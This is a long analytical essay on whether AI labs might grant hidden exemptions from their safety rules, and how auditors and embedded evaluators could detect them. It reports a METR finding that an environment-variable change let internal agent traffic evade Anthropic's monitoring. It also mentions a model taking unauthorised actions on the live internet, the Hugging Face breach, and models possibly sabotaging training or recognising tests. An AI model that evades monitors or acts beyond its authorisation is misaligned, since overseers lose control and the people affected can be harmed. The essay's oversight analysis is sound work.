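Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before their first release. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that the companies had set up the board's processes in 2021. According to Windows Central, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the board's approval.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, had given a similar secondhand account to the *New York Times* in June 2024. He said the safety board learned of the 2022 test from reports that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was acting strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied that the tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, with approval from a predecessor of the safety board.

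*The New Yorker* covered the story again in April 2026. *OpenAI #16*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the magazine's finding that Altman had briefed OpenAI's directors for many hours without mentioning that Microsoft had skipped "a required safety review". After a meeting, an employee took one director, Tasha McCauley, aside and asked if she knew about "the breach". Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that it was "just kind of completely ignored".

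Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* adds that Microsoft reversed its denial after the article came out and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. Only Madhyamam seems to report this confirmation. Microsoft's earlier statements don't settle the matter. It told Semafor in 2023 that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 with "earlier models", which could be true whether or not it tested GPT-4 there in 2022.

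Microsoft has reportedly admitted using the model, but the missing approval is still an allegation. Several accounts agree that approval was missing, though they may all come from the same few people at OpenAI. If they are right, the case fits much of the definition. Microsoft helped run the board whose review it skipped, the board in effect excused it by doing nothing, and OpenAI's directors heard about it from an employee in passing.

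The rule may not have been public when the test took place. Microsoft described the board in 2023, after the test, and people outside the two companies can't have relied on a review they hadn't heard of. But Microsoft also wrote in that description that it had "exercised this review process" for GPT-4. If Microsoft knew by then that an early version had skipped the review, it misled readers from then on by leaving that out.

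### Unauthorised changes to Grok

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's system prompt. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI's statement that the existing review process for prompt changes "was circumvented". The company had given the same explanation for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025).

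If xAI's account is accurate, somebody evaded the rule and nobody in charge waived it, so the third condition fails. But xAI investigated itself, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out that the company didn't say what happened to the staff involved. A company would also be tempted to call a change "unauthorised" if somebody senior had ordered it. There is no public evidence that anyone did, and an outsider has no way to check.

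The review process seems to have been an internal practice that the public heard about only when it failed. The change was hard to conceal for long because its effects appeared in Grok's replies to users.

xAI then published Grok's system prompts, which made changes easier to spot but didn't prevent the next scandal. In July 2025 Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a directive from its instructions, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). A published prompt is also of limited use for finding a favoured user, because readers can't tell whether every account receives the same one.

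### No proved case

None of these cases has been proved to meet all five conditions. The test in India comes closest, but it falls short on the evidence and on whether the rule was public at the time.

| Case | General, public rule | Favoured party released from it | Granted by those in control | Concealed | Important enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Yes, but ambiguous | Alleged; OpenAI disputes it | OpenAI admits choosing the reading | No | Arguable |
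| OpenAI's July 2026 tests | None found for such tests | No evidence | Admitted | No evidence | Yes |
| Anthropic's July 2026 tests | None found for such tests | No evidence | Admitted | No evidence | Yes |
| Missing risk tiers | Yes, but qualified | Alleged for every major release, so none favoured | Unknown | No | Arguable |
| GPT-4 in India | Doubtful in 2022 | Alleged; Microsoft denied it in 2024 | Alleged, after the event | Alleged | Arguable |
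| Changes to Grok | Apparently internal | Skipped review admitted; beneficiary unknown | xAI says no | Briefly | Yes |

The lack of a proved case is only weak evidence that labs don't grant hidden exemptions. The cases in the table came to light because a model misbehaved where others could see it, a company published an incomplete report or searched its own files, or insiders talked. An exemption for one discreet customer might never be exposed in any of these ways. Alameda's exemption at FTX stayed hidden from the public for over two years.

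### From exchanges and fund managers to AI labs

No case has been proved against an AI lab, and the reason to suspect labs is mainly an analogy with FTX and the mutual funds. There, the people who wrote a rule could waive it, they gained by waiving it, and outsiders couldn't see them do it. If the same is true of AI labs, they have the same opportunity and a similar temptation.

Labs write their own rules. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that under California's law "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are", as long as they follow them afterwards. Whether a few people could waive a rule quietly depends on the rule. Bankman-Fried needed only a couple of programmers to do this. At a lab, a single engineer might be enough to change the settings on one account, but dozens of people would probably notice if the lab launched a major model without testing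 it. Large groups can keep secrets too, as Volkswagen's engineers and supervisors did when they hid their software from regulators for years.

The second premise is more plausible for projects than for customers. Safeguards can slow research. OpenAI said that its stricter controls after the breach came "at the cost of research velocity", and Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A lab racing its competitors would gain from secretly exempting its most important project from such safeguards. It has less reason to exempt a customer secretly, because it can openly sell access with looser safeguards, as OpenAI does to vetted security professionals.

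Lab leaders also have a selfish reason to keep safeguards on, since a disaster caused by an unguarded model could ruin the company. This probably restrains them somewhat, but a similar risk didn't stop Bankman-Fried from granting Alameda the privileges that ruined FTX.

The third premise is mostly true, because outsiders can't see who inside a lab has a model without safeguards. They can read what the lab publishes and see what its public products do, which is how the Midas Project noticed the missing tiers and users noticed Grok's behavior.

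All three premises could hold without any lab having a hidden exemption. FTX and the fund managers are well known because they were caught, and nobody has counted the exchanges and funds that had the same opportunity and behaved honestly. Of the three diesels West Virginia University tested, one was mostly clean. The analogy is a good reason to check AI labs, but it is very weak evidence of how likely a check is to find anything.

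### No exhaust to measure

A more serious objection is that the detection methods used on banks and carmakers may not work on AI labs. A bank's records have to agree with other people's, because one party's debt is another party's asset. Anyone with the right equipment can measure a car's exhaust. When a lab uses a model internally, the result is text on its own computers, and no outside record has to match it. Switching off classifiers for one account would save some computing power, but too little to notice on an electricity bill.

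Outsiders also need a standard to compare a measurement with. The West Virginia team had a legal limit, but a lab's promise of "appropriate" safeguards is less exact.

This objection means that exemptions are harder to find, but not that they are less likely. Company leaders have less to fear from granting one if they know that outsiders have nothing to measure.

Some outside records exist because models sometimes act on other people's systems. Hugging Face had its own evidence of the intrusion. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in August 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic had supplied the model without cyber safeguards, but the institute ran the test and could report the result itself. Such records serve the same purpose as SIMEX's margin figures did in the Barings case.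 They would not reveal a favoured user who asks an unguarded model for instructions and reads the answer, because that involves nobody else's system.

Labs may keep better records than FTX did. Anthropic started its review on July 23 and had identified all three incidents by the next day, including one from April. Someone with the same access might find an exemption just as quickly. But Anthropic decided which runs to include and what to look for, and it could not have found a run that was missing from its records.

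## What an auditor needs to see to rule out a hidden exemption

An outside auditor who works only from the records a lab supplies is no better able than Anthropic was to find a missing run, and must also consider that someone may have left it out on purpose.

Suppose a lab's framework promises that classifiers check every request to its public model, except requests from vetted partners. The lab keeps a register of 200 such partners. The lab's chief executive part-owns a small biotechnology company, and has an engineer switch off the classifiers for that company's account without vetting the company or adding it to the register. An auditor who checks all 200 partners in the register will correctly find that the lab vetted every one, but will miss the biotechnology company's exemption because the company isn't in the register.

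Accountants call this a problem of completeness. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, contrasts it with occurrence, which is whether recorded transactions happened. An auditor tests occurrence by tracing selected ledger entries back to invoices and customers' orders. To test completeness, the auditor starts with the orders and checks that each one reached the ledger, because an omitted sale has no ledger entry to trace.

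The lab's register corresponds to the ledger. The auditor would have to start with records created when customers use the model, such as invoices or request logs, and check whether a classifier examined each customer's traffic. Any customer whose traffic was not examined should be in the register. This check would reveal the biotech company's exemption unless someone had also removed its invoices and request records. The auditor therefore has to check whether the starting records are complete too, and continue until reaching a record that management could not have edited.

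### How auditors search for related parties

Financial auditors have an international standard, ISA 550, for identifying "related parties" that a company might secretly favour. These include the company's controlling owners and other businesses under the same control. Alameda, for example, was a related party of FTX.

The Financial Reporting Council, Britain's audit regulator, publishes a UK version. Under the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 550* (2025), an auditor works roughly as follows:

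1. Ask management who the related parties are and what business the company did with them. In later years, the auditor can compare the answers with earlier lists.
2. Ask management and others, such as in-house lawyers and the staff who process unusual transactions, how the company approves these dealings.
3. Look for parties that management left out. The auditor must read board minutes and confirmations from banks and lawyers, and may also use tax returns, shareholder registers and senior managers' contracts.
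4. Read the contract behind any significant unusual deal with a related party. Judge whether it makes business sense and matches management's explanation, and check who approved it.
5. If an undisclosed party turns up, ask for every transaction with it, find out why the company's controls missed it, and consider whether there are others.
6. Get management to sign a statement that it has disclosed every related party it knows of.

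The FRC warns that approval may prove little if one person dominates the company. Signs of dominance include a lack of debate about that person's proposals, or a founder who still plays a leading role in management. If the chief executive had signed a form approving the biotech company's exemption, the signature would show who wanted the exemption but not that anyone had independently considered it.

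FTX's auditor, Prager Metis, asked about related parties. CPA Practice Advisor's *Prager Metis to Pay $1.95 Million to Settle SEC Charges* reports that FTX disclosed in a questionnaire that Alameda provided it with cash management and research services. FTX also supplied the agreements, which Bankman-Fried had signed for both companies. These answers didn't cover the exemption, which FTX gave to Alameda. The signatures should have prompted more questions, but Thomson Reuters' *Prager Metis Settles SEC Charges for Faulty FTX Audits* reports that the auditor largely excluded Alameda from its work.

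A lab's favoured party does not have to be a relative or business partner of anyone in management. Canary got its privileges because it was a lucrative customer. An auditor should therefore look for unusual treatment first, then find out who benefits from it.

### How auditors search for management override

A separate standard, ISA 240, deals with fraud, including cases where managers override their own company's controls. The IAASB, the international board that writes these standards, issued *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), which applies to accounting periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' reprint, *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), requires auditors to treat override as a risk at every company, however trustworthy the managers seem.

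The auditor concentrates on journal entries, the individual records that make up the accounts, because managers can falsify results by adding or changing them. The auditor asks the staff who process entries about anything unusual, obtains evidence that the list of entries is complete, and tests entries made at the end of the period. The auditor also decides whether to test entries from the rest of the year.

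Automation doesn't remove the risk, because managers can change the amounts that a system posts automatically and may leave "little or no visible evidence" of the change. The biotech company's exemption is similar, because the classifiers run automatically for everyone else, but changing one setting turns them off for a single account.

Staff who know an auditor's routine can hide things, so the auditor must make some of the work unpredictable, for example by arriving unannounced or using software to examine every entry instead of a sample. If managers might manipulate the data, the auditor can extract it directly from the company's systems instead of accepting a file. The auditor can also write to outsiders to confirm what the company has said and ask whether there are any side agreements. In one of the standard's examples, a bank replies that a subsidiary's supposed account does not exist.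 Management's refusal to let the auditor write to someone may also be a warning sign.

ISA 240 also requires auditors to compare a company's past estimates with what later happened, to see whether management is biased. A lab's judgement that a model falls below a risk threshold is a kind of estimate. An auditor could compare earlier judgements with what the models later proved able to do, and check whether the most lenient judgements were about the projects that executives cared about most. This could reveal favouritism even if nobody had changed a setting.

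### The same search at a lab

The auditor would first need a list of every model version and every account, including saved checkpoints, helpful-only models, versions made for particular customers, and accounts used by staff and testers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns of "portfolio blindness", in which an audit correctly finds that the main product is well controlled but misses a riskier version elsewhere.

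This list should come from a source that management does not control, which is difficult to find at a lab. A cloud provider may know how much computing power a lab rented, but probably not which customers' classifiers are off. The auditor could ask customers directly, but the FRC warns that such answers are less useful if the company can influence the person replying, and here the chief executive part-owns the biotech company. The auditor's best available option may be to query the billing and account systems personally and compare the results.

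Next, the auditor would compare each account's settings with the published rule. In the example, 201 accounts have their classifiers off, but the register lists only 200. The auditor needs the history of the settings as well as their current values, because the engineer could switch the biotech company's classifiers back on for the week of the audit. Some of Alameda's privileges were written into the code, so the auditor would also need to read the code that decides when a classifier runs and confirm that the lab is using that version.

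Finally, the auditor would check who requested and approved every exception and who owns the company that benefits. A biotech company missing from the register might be a vetted partner that a clerk forgot to add. If its paperwork is also missing and the lab's chief executive is listed as a shareholder, an innocent explanation is much less likely. The auditor should then search for other exemptions, just as ISA 550 requires financial auditors to consider whether there are others after they find an undisclosed related party.

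### Reviewing a lab against its own framework

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how an outsider could check whether a lab follows its framework. It doesn't cover whether the framework is good enough.

Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of reviewer. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) have experience with compliance reviews and confidential information but know little about frontier AI. Firms that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, know the technology but had never done a compliance review. The other candidates are consultancies, AI audit firms, security audit firms and law firms. For a more ambitious review, the researchers suggest that a Big Four firm hire an evaluation firm as a subcontractor.

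One argument for using law firms as auditors is that legal privilege can protect their findings. That protection may make a company more willing to be candid, but it is a drawback for outsiders, as it was with Facebook's 2019 review of cross-check.

The reviewer could use four kinds of information, which would differ greatly in what they revealed about the biotech company:

- **Structural sources** include organisation charts, board minutes and signed statements from managers. They would reveal nothing if the board never discussed the exemption.
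- **Procedural sources** include approval emails and request tickets. They would help if the chief executive had made the request in writing.
- **Operational sources** include staff interviews and watching employees carry out a task from start to finish. The engineer might mention the exemption, or might stay silent for fear of retaliation.
- **Technical sources** include system logs and tests of live systems. They could reveal the exemption even if nobody had written or spoken about it.

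Homewood and colleagues describe several ways to judge compliance. A reviewer can grade compliance with each commitment as written in the framework, which takes little effort but leaves vague promises open to interpretation. Alternatively, the lab or a contractor can turn each commitment into specific controls that the reviewer marks as present or absent. A useful control would be that every account runs with classifiers unless the register lists it. A reviewer could also grade the maturity of the lab's processes on a five-level scale, but a lab with excellent processes could still have one secretly exempt account.

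The lab then decides what to publish. In the most basic version, a Big Four firm reads only structural sources and the lab announces only that a review took place. This would be true, but readers would learn almost nothing about exemptions from it. In the most thorough version, the reviewer uses all four kinds of information every year, the lab publishes a summary, and customers and government bodies receive more detail in confidence. The lab would also delay certain releases or other work until it had fixed failures in key areas.

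However, Homewood and colleagues would let companies withhold sources they consider particularly sensitive or costly to provide. A list of accounts with weakened safeguards could easily qualify, so a review might leave out the records that would expose the biotech company. At a minimum, the published result should disclose what the lab withheld.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers also need to know how much an audit depends on the lab's honesty. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit. They thought the two highest levels could be ready in 2027 only if large investments began soon. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

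| Level | Duration | Main access | Estimated cost | Expected readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system; signed statements from the company | $300,000–$600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of logs, decision records, interviews across departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
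| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor would test the lab's public model with the classifiers on and off, and could discover that the classifiers work badly. But the auditor would be using a test account, and would mostly accept the lab's statement that only registered partners are exempt. If that statement were false, the audit would not reveal it, though a signature from the chief executive might help a prosecutor later.

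**AAL-2.** The auditor would rely mainly on direct evidence, repeat some of the lab's own tests, and read records of how it made decisions. A careless exemption, such as one approved by email, might well come to light. But Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditors at this level assume the areas they sample are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them. Neither assumption holds in the example. The auditor would also check that customers receive the audited model, but this wouldn't reveal the exemption, because the biotech company does receive that model and lacks only the separate classifiers.

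At AAL-3, the auditor could inspect any system, interview all relevant staff and review safety exceptions as the lab makes them. The auditor would also track computing power to find undisclosed training runs, but that would not reveal a single account without classifiers. Listing the settings of every account would probably expose the biotech company's exemption. The audit could still fail if someone tampered with the monitoring or several people colluded. As FTX showed, collusion might not take many people.

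Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 for a company that is trying to cheat, and they think auditors could rule out material deception only at this level. They expect audits at this level to detect "shadow systems with safeguards removed" and selective disclosure. In the example, logs would record which safeguards applied to each request, and the auditor would notice if anyone altered them. The hardware would certify which software had produced the logs, and several independent teams would check the results. To evade detection, the chief executive would need a method that nobody had anticipated. But if an executive had privately told one team to read a rule leniently, the technical records might look normal, and the auditors would still depend on messages and interviews.

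In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Even if every lab followed this advice, a clean audit report would not rule out a hidden exemption, because neither level is designed to catch deliberate concealment. The audits would still be worth having because they would make careless exemptions harder to keep and force dishonest executives to lie to more people.

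### Cost

An audit costs money and takes employees' time. Homewood and colleagues accept that smaller companies may be unable to afford a review, and Brundage and colleagues would reserve the higher levels for cases where mistakes matter more. They also hope automation will reduce the cost. This objection is weak for the largest labs. California's main duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and a $5 million audit would cost a company of that size 1% of its revenue.

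Some ways of saving money would make a hidden exemption harder to find. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a lab first review itself and fix any problems before the outside reviewers arrive. This is sensible for honest mistakes, but it would also give the chief executive time to restore the biotech company's classifiers. Part of the outside review should therefore be unannounced and cover earlier months.

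### Secrecy and security

Labs have good reasons to be careful about which reviewers they admit, because a reviewer might leak trade secrets or reveal weaknesses that would help someone steal a model. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They say a lab can reduce this risk by vetting reviewers, logging every file they open, and letting them read the most sensitive documents only in a supervised room. Reviewers may also find security problems that the lab missed.

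Brundage and colleagues add that auditors could work on the lab's premises or use secure test environments that also stop the lab from watching the tests. They think auditors should draw adverse conclusions if the lab refuses access without a good reason.

They also mention dividing an audit so that different people see different parts of the company. This limits the damage from a leak, but it could hide an exemption. If one auditor sees the account settings and another sees the chief executive's investments, neither would have reason to suspect the biotech company. ISA 550 requires members of an audit team to share what they learn about related parties, and a divided audit of a lab would need someone with the authority to share such information among the auditors.

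### Auditors paid by the company they audit

The most serious objection is that an auditor may not want to find anything. If the lab chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor could lose its next contract by writing an unwelcome report. Homewood and colleagues note that audit firms also have a reputation to protect, which gives them a reason to report what they find. But even unpaid evaluators depend on a lab's goodwill for access to its next model.

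A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that these incentives matter a great deal. According to 3ie, an organisation that evaluates development programmes, 240 of the 473 industrial plants in the experiment continued to choose and pay their own environmental auditors. The other 233 had auditors assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent agencies rechecked some of these auditors' reports, and in the second year the auditors earned a bonus for accuracy.

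*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues) found that auditors under the old system routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Under the new system, auditors reported more truthfully and plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors.

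Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no shares in the company they audit and to charge fees that don't depend on the result. They think this isn't enough, because an auditor may still hope for more work, and suggest that insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or an industry levy could pay instead. They don't recommend a particular model, but at AAL-3 the money must come from someone other than the audited company. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI or might sell audits, so they have an interest in more auditing, although independent payment would reduce their freedom to negotiate with labs.

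Changing who pays the auditors would probably help less at a lab than it did in Gujarat unless someone could also check the auditors' work. An inspector can return to a factory and measure its chimney again, but a second auditor could check whether the first missed the biotech company's exemption only if the lab gave both of them access to the same account settings and their history.

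## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work in their offices. An auditor would have to be there to see live account settings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal as "employee-like access" to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. Someone with that much access might well find a hidden exemption. So far evaluators have had much less access, and most have studied how models behave rather than whether the lab applies its rules to everyone.

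### A setting that switched off monitoring

METR made the first such visit in March 2026. One of its employees spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about. In one case, changing an environment variable (a setting that a program reads when it runs) made Anthropic's software misclassify traffic from internal agents, so the traffic was much less likely to be monitored. METR said the flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

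This was a bug, and nobody has suggested that Anthropic used it to excuse anyone. But a deliberate exemption from monitoring could look just like it, and a tester with only the public product could not have found the bug. The visit is the best evidence so far that one competent person inside a lab can find this kind of problem quickly. To show that an exemption was deliberate, the evaluator would also have to find out who changed the setting and why.

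A visit to OpenAI in July and August was less promising. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days there investigating how OpenAI's agents had behaved during the Hugging Face breach. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They asked how OpenAI had put together the datasets and requested a more comprehensive set of transcripts. These were good questions about whether the data was complete, but the investigators had to rely on OpenAI to answer them.

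### Why Apollo wants evaluators inside

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company before anyone outside knows about it, for example by sabotaging its successor's training. Many risks also depend on the procedures and controls around the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use. Apollo adds that models may recognise when someone is testing them.

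Testing a released model may not detect a hidden exemption from a lab's safety procedures. If a lab lets one research team run a checkpoint without monitoring, for example, the released model may be no different as a result, and then even a perfect test of it would not reveal the exemption.

Apollo has a stake in this argument, which it made while preparing to become an embedded evaluator. The argument is still right about the breach, since the model that did most of the damage was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

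A lab can also send evaluators information about its internal use of AI without having them work inside the company. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved what non-public information METR could disclose. This process covers far more than a test of one released model. But if a company's staff had left an exempted project out of their answers, METR would have had little chance of noticing.

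### The September pledges and the White House Accord

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that labs must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. According to Charnock and colleagues, Amodei considers embedded evaluators key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. Finding a hidden exemption requires similar verification.

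On September 12, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-like access too. Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, expressed general support for the idea. In November, Amodei went further and proposed that legislation include embedded evaluators with employee-like access (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

Some people at OpenAI soon doubted that Altman's promise would last. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote a letter to its oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, urging the company to honour the pledge. They worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving auditors "much more limited access and scope".

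OpenAI announced its programme on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which presented it as meeting the company's commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and did not mention Altman's pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz accepts that the programme plausibly satisfies the Accord but thinks it falls short of what Altman promised. If he is right, a company could comply with the Accord without giving evaluators employee-like access.

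### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had already returned to Anthropic when Amodei made his pledge. It stayed from August 12 to October 29, this time to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews. They also studied internal data on benchmark results, headcount, AI use and training compute. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

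Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could also redact anything non-public from METR's report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

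That reason is plausible, given the subject. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence was withheld, but must take METR's word for much of it.

METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's August Risk Report, with access to a private version, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

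This review may be more relevant to hidden exemptions than the headline estimate is, because a lab can favour a model by judging generously that it is below a threshold. METR, an outsider, checked that judgement against private evidence and published an answer that Anthropic can't have welcomed. METR did not suggest that Anthropic had favoured any model, and honest people could disagree about such a threshold.

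### OpenAI's four evaluators

OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave. Goodfire is a company that works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.

| Arrangement | Subject | What the evaluators were to examine |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (one person, three weeks) | Monitoring of internal agents | Part of the monitoring system |
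| METR and Redwood at OpenAI (six days) | The Hugging Face breach | Transcripts and datasets from OpenAI |
| METR at Anthropic (11 weeks) | Whether AI is speeding up research | Internal data, interviews and a private Risk Report |
| Apollo at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
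| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | How good OpenAI's alignment tests are | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The internal workings of models |

Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce describes the arrangement as "not comparable" to employee-like access and expects a broader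 assessment in early 2027.

OpenAI selected a reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from scores for its attempts) for METR to assess, and METR sets its own priorities within that run. The two have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

Goodfire's arrangement is the least like an audit. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make models safer, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. That makes Goodfire look more independent than a subsidiary would, but its role still isn't to judge whether OpenAI follows its own rules.

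Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, said the company was giving evaluators "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

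The lack of access to Slack matters a great deal for detecting exemptions, because an engineer who switches off a safeguard for someone might never write a formal memo about it but would quite likely discuss it in a message.

### A scope agreed in advance

Inspectors in other industries also work within limits. Charnock and colleagues note that the European Central Bank sets the scope of its bank inspections beforehand, and that international nuclear inspectors can visit only agreed points within declared facilities. A lab may limit evaluators to one subject to protect its trade secrets, and evaluators with six weeks can't study everything, so such a limit doesn't necessarily mean the lab is hiding something.

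But an agreed scope is a serious weakness when somebody wants to conceal an exemption, because the people who granted the exemption may help decide where the evaluators look. They could avoid a suspicious refusal by offering full access to one training run, knowing that the exempted project was elsewhere.

Some sensible security measures make undisclosed exemptions harder for evaluators to find. Charnock and colleagues suggest physically separating evaluators from operations unrelated to the assessment so that they don't overhear secrets. That would also stop them from overhearing that a favoured team has been excused from monitoring. To balance this, the researchers recommend that developers give evaluators any further information they ask for or explain their specific reason for refusing.

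They also mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let a company with something to hide leave as soon as the evaluators were close to finding it.

### What employees can tell evaluators

Apollo's agreement is stricter about information from discussions with OpenAI employees, which Apollo can't publish unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

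Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo evaluator that one project's agents run without monitoring because an executive asked for it. The evaluator could check this in the monitoring records, if those records fall within the agreed scope. Otherwise Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for confirmation, and the request might reach the executive or their staff. If OpenAI declined, the public would learn that Apollo had asked about something and received no confirmation, but not what the engineer had said.

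There is a good case for some rule like this. Engineers can be wrong about projects they don't work on, and a company shouldn't have to answer in public for every casual remark. Asking for confirmation is also a decent way to clear up honest misunderstandings. But the rule works badly against concealment, and an evaluator can't always tell concealment from an honest misunderstanding.

When an OpenAI employee whom the company has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's evaluators, Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and request official statements about things they learn informally. Even so, an employee who is afraid of a manager is unlikely to approach the evaluators if the company has to be told first. Noreen Harrington exposed Canary's trading by going to an outside investigator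 who did not need the fund managers' permission to listen.

This undoes one of the main benefits of working on site. Charnock and colleagues point out that employees may tell evaluators more in informal conversations than through formal channels, including concerns they have not raised with management. Those conversations are especially useful to someone looking for a hidden exemption.

### The right to describe the gaps

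Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats "meta-transparency", the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of Apollo's work, as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

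Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its findings. If an evaluator asked for a list of every account with its classifiers off and the lab refused, readers would still learn something important from the refusal. A lab might also think harder before refusing if it knew the refusal would become public.

However, evaluators can report only the gaps they know about. If nobody tells Transluce about an exempted project, it won't know to ask for the records, and the project won't appear among the requests that OpenAI declined. The right also depends on evaluators choosing to ask awkward questions, and those who want to be invited back have a reason not to.

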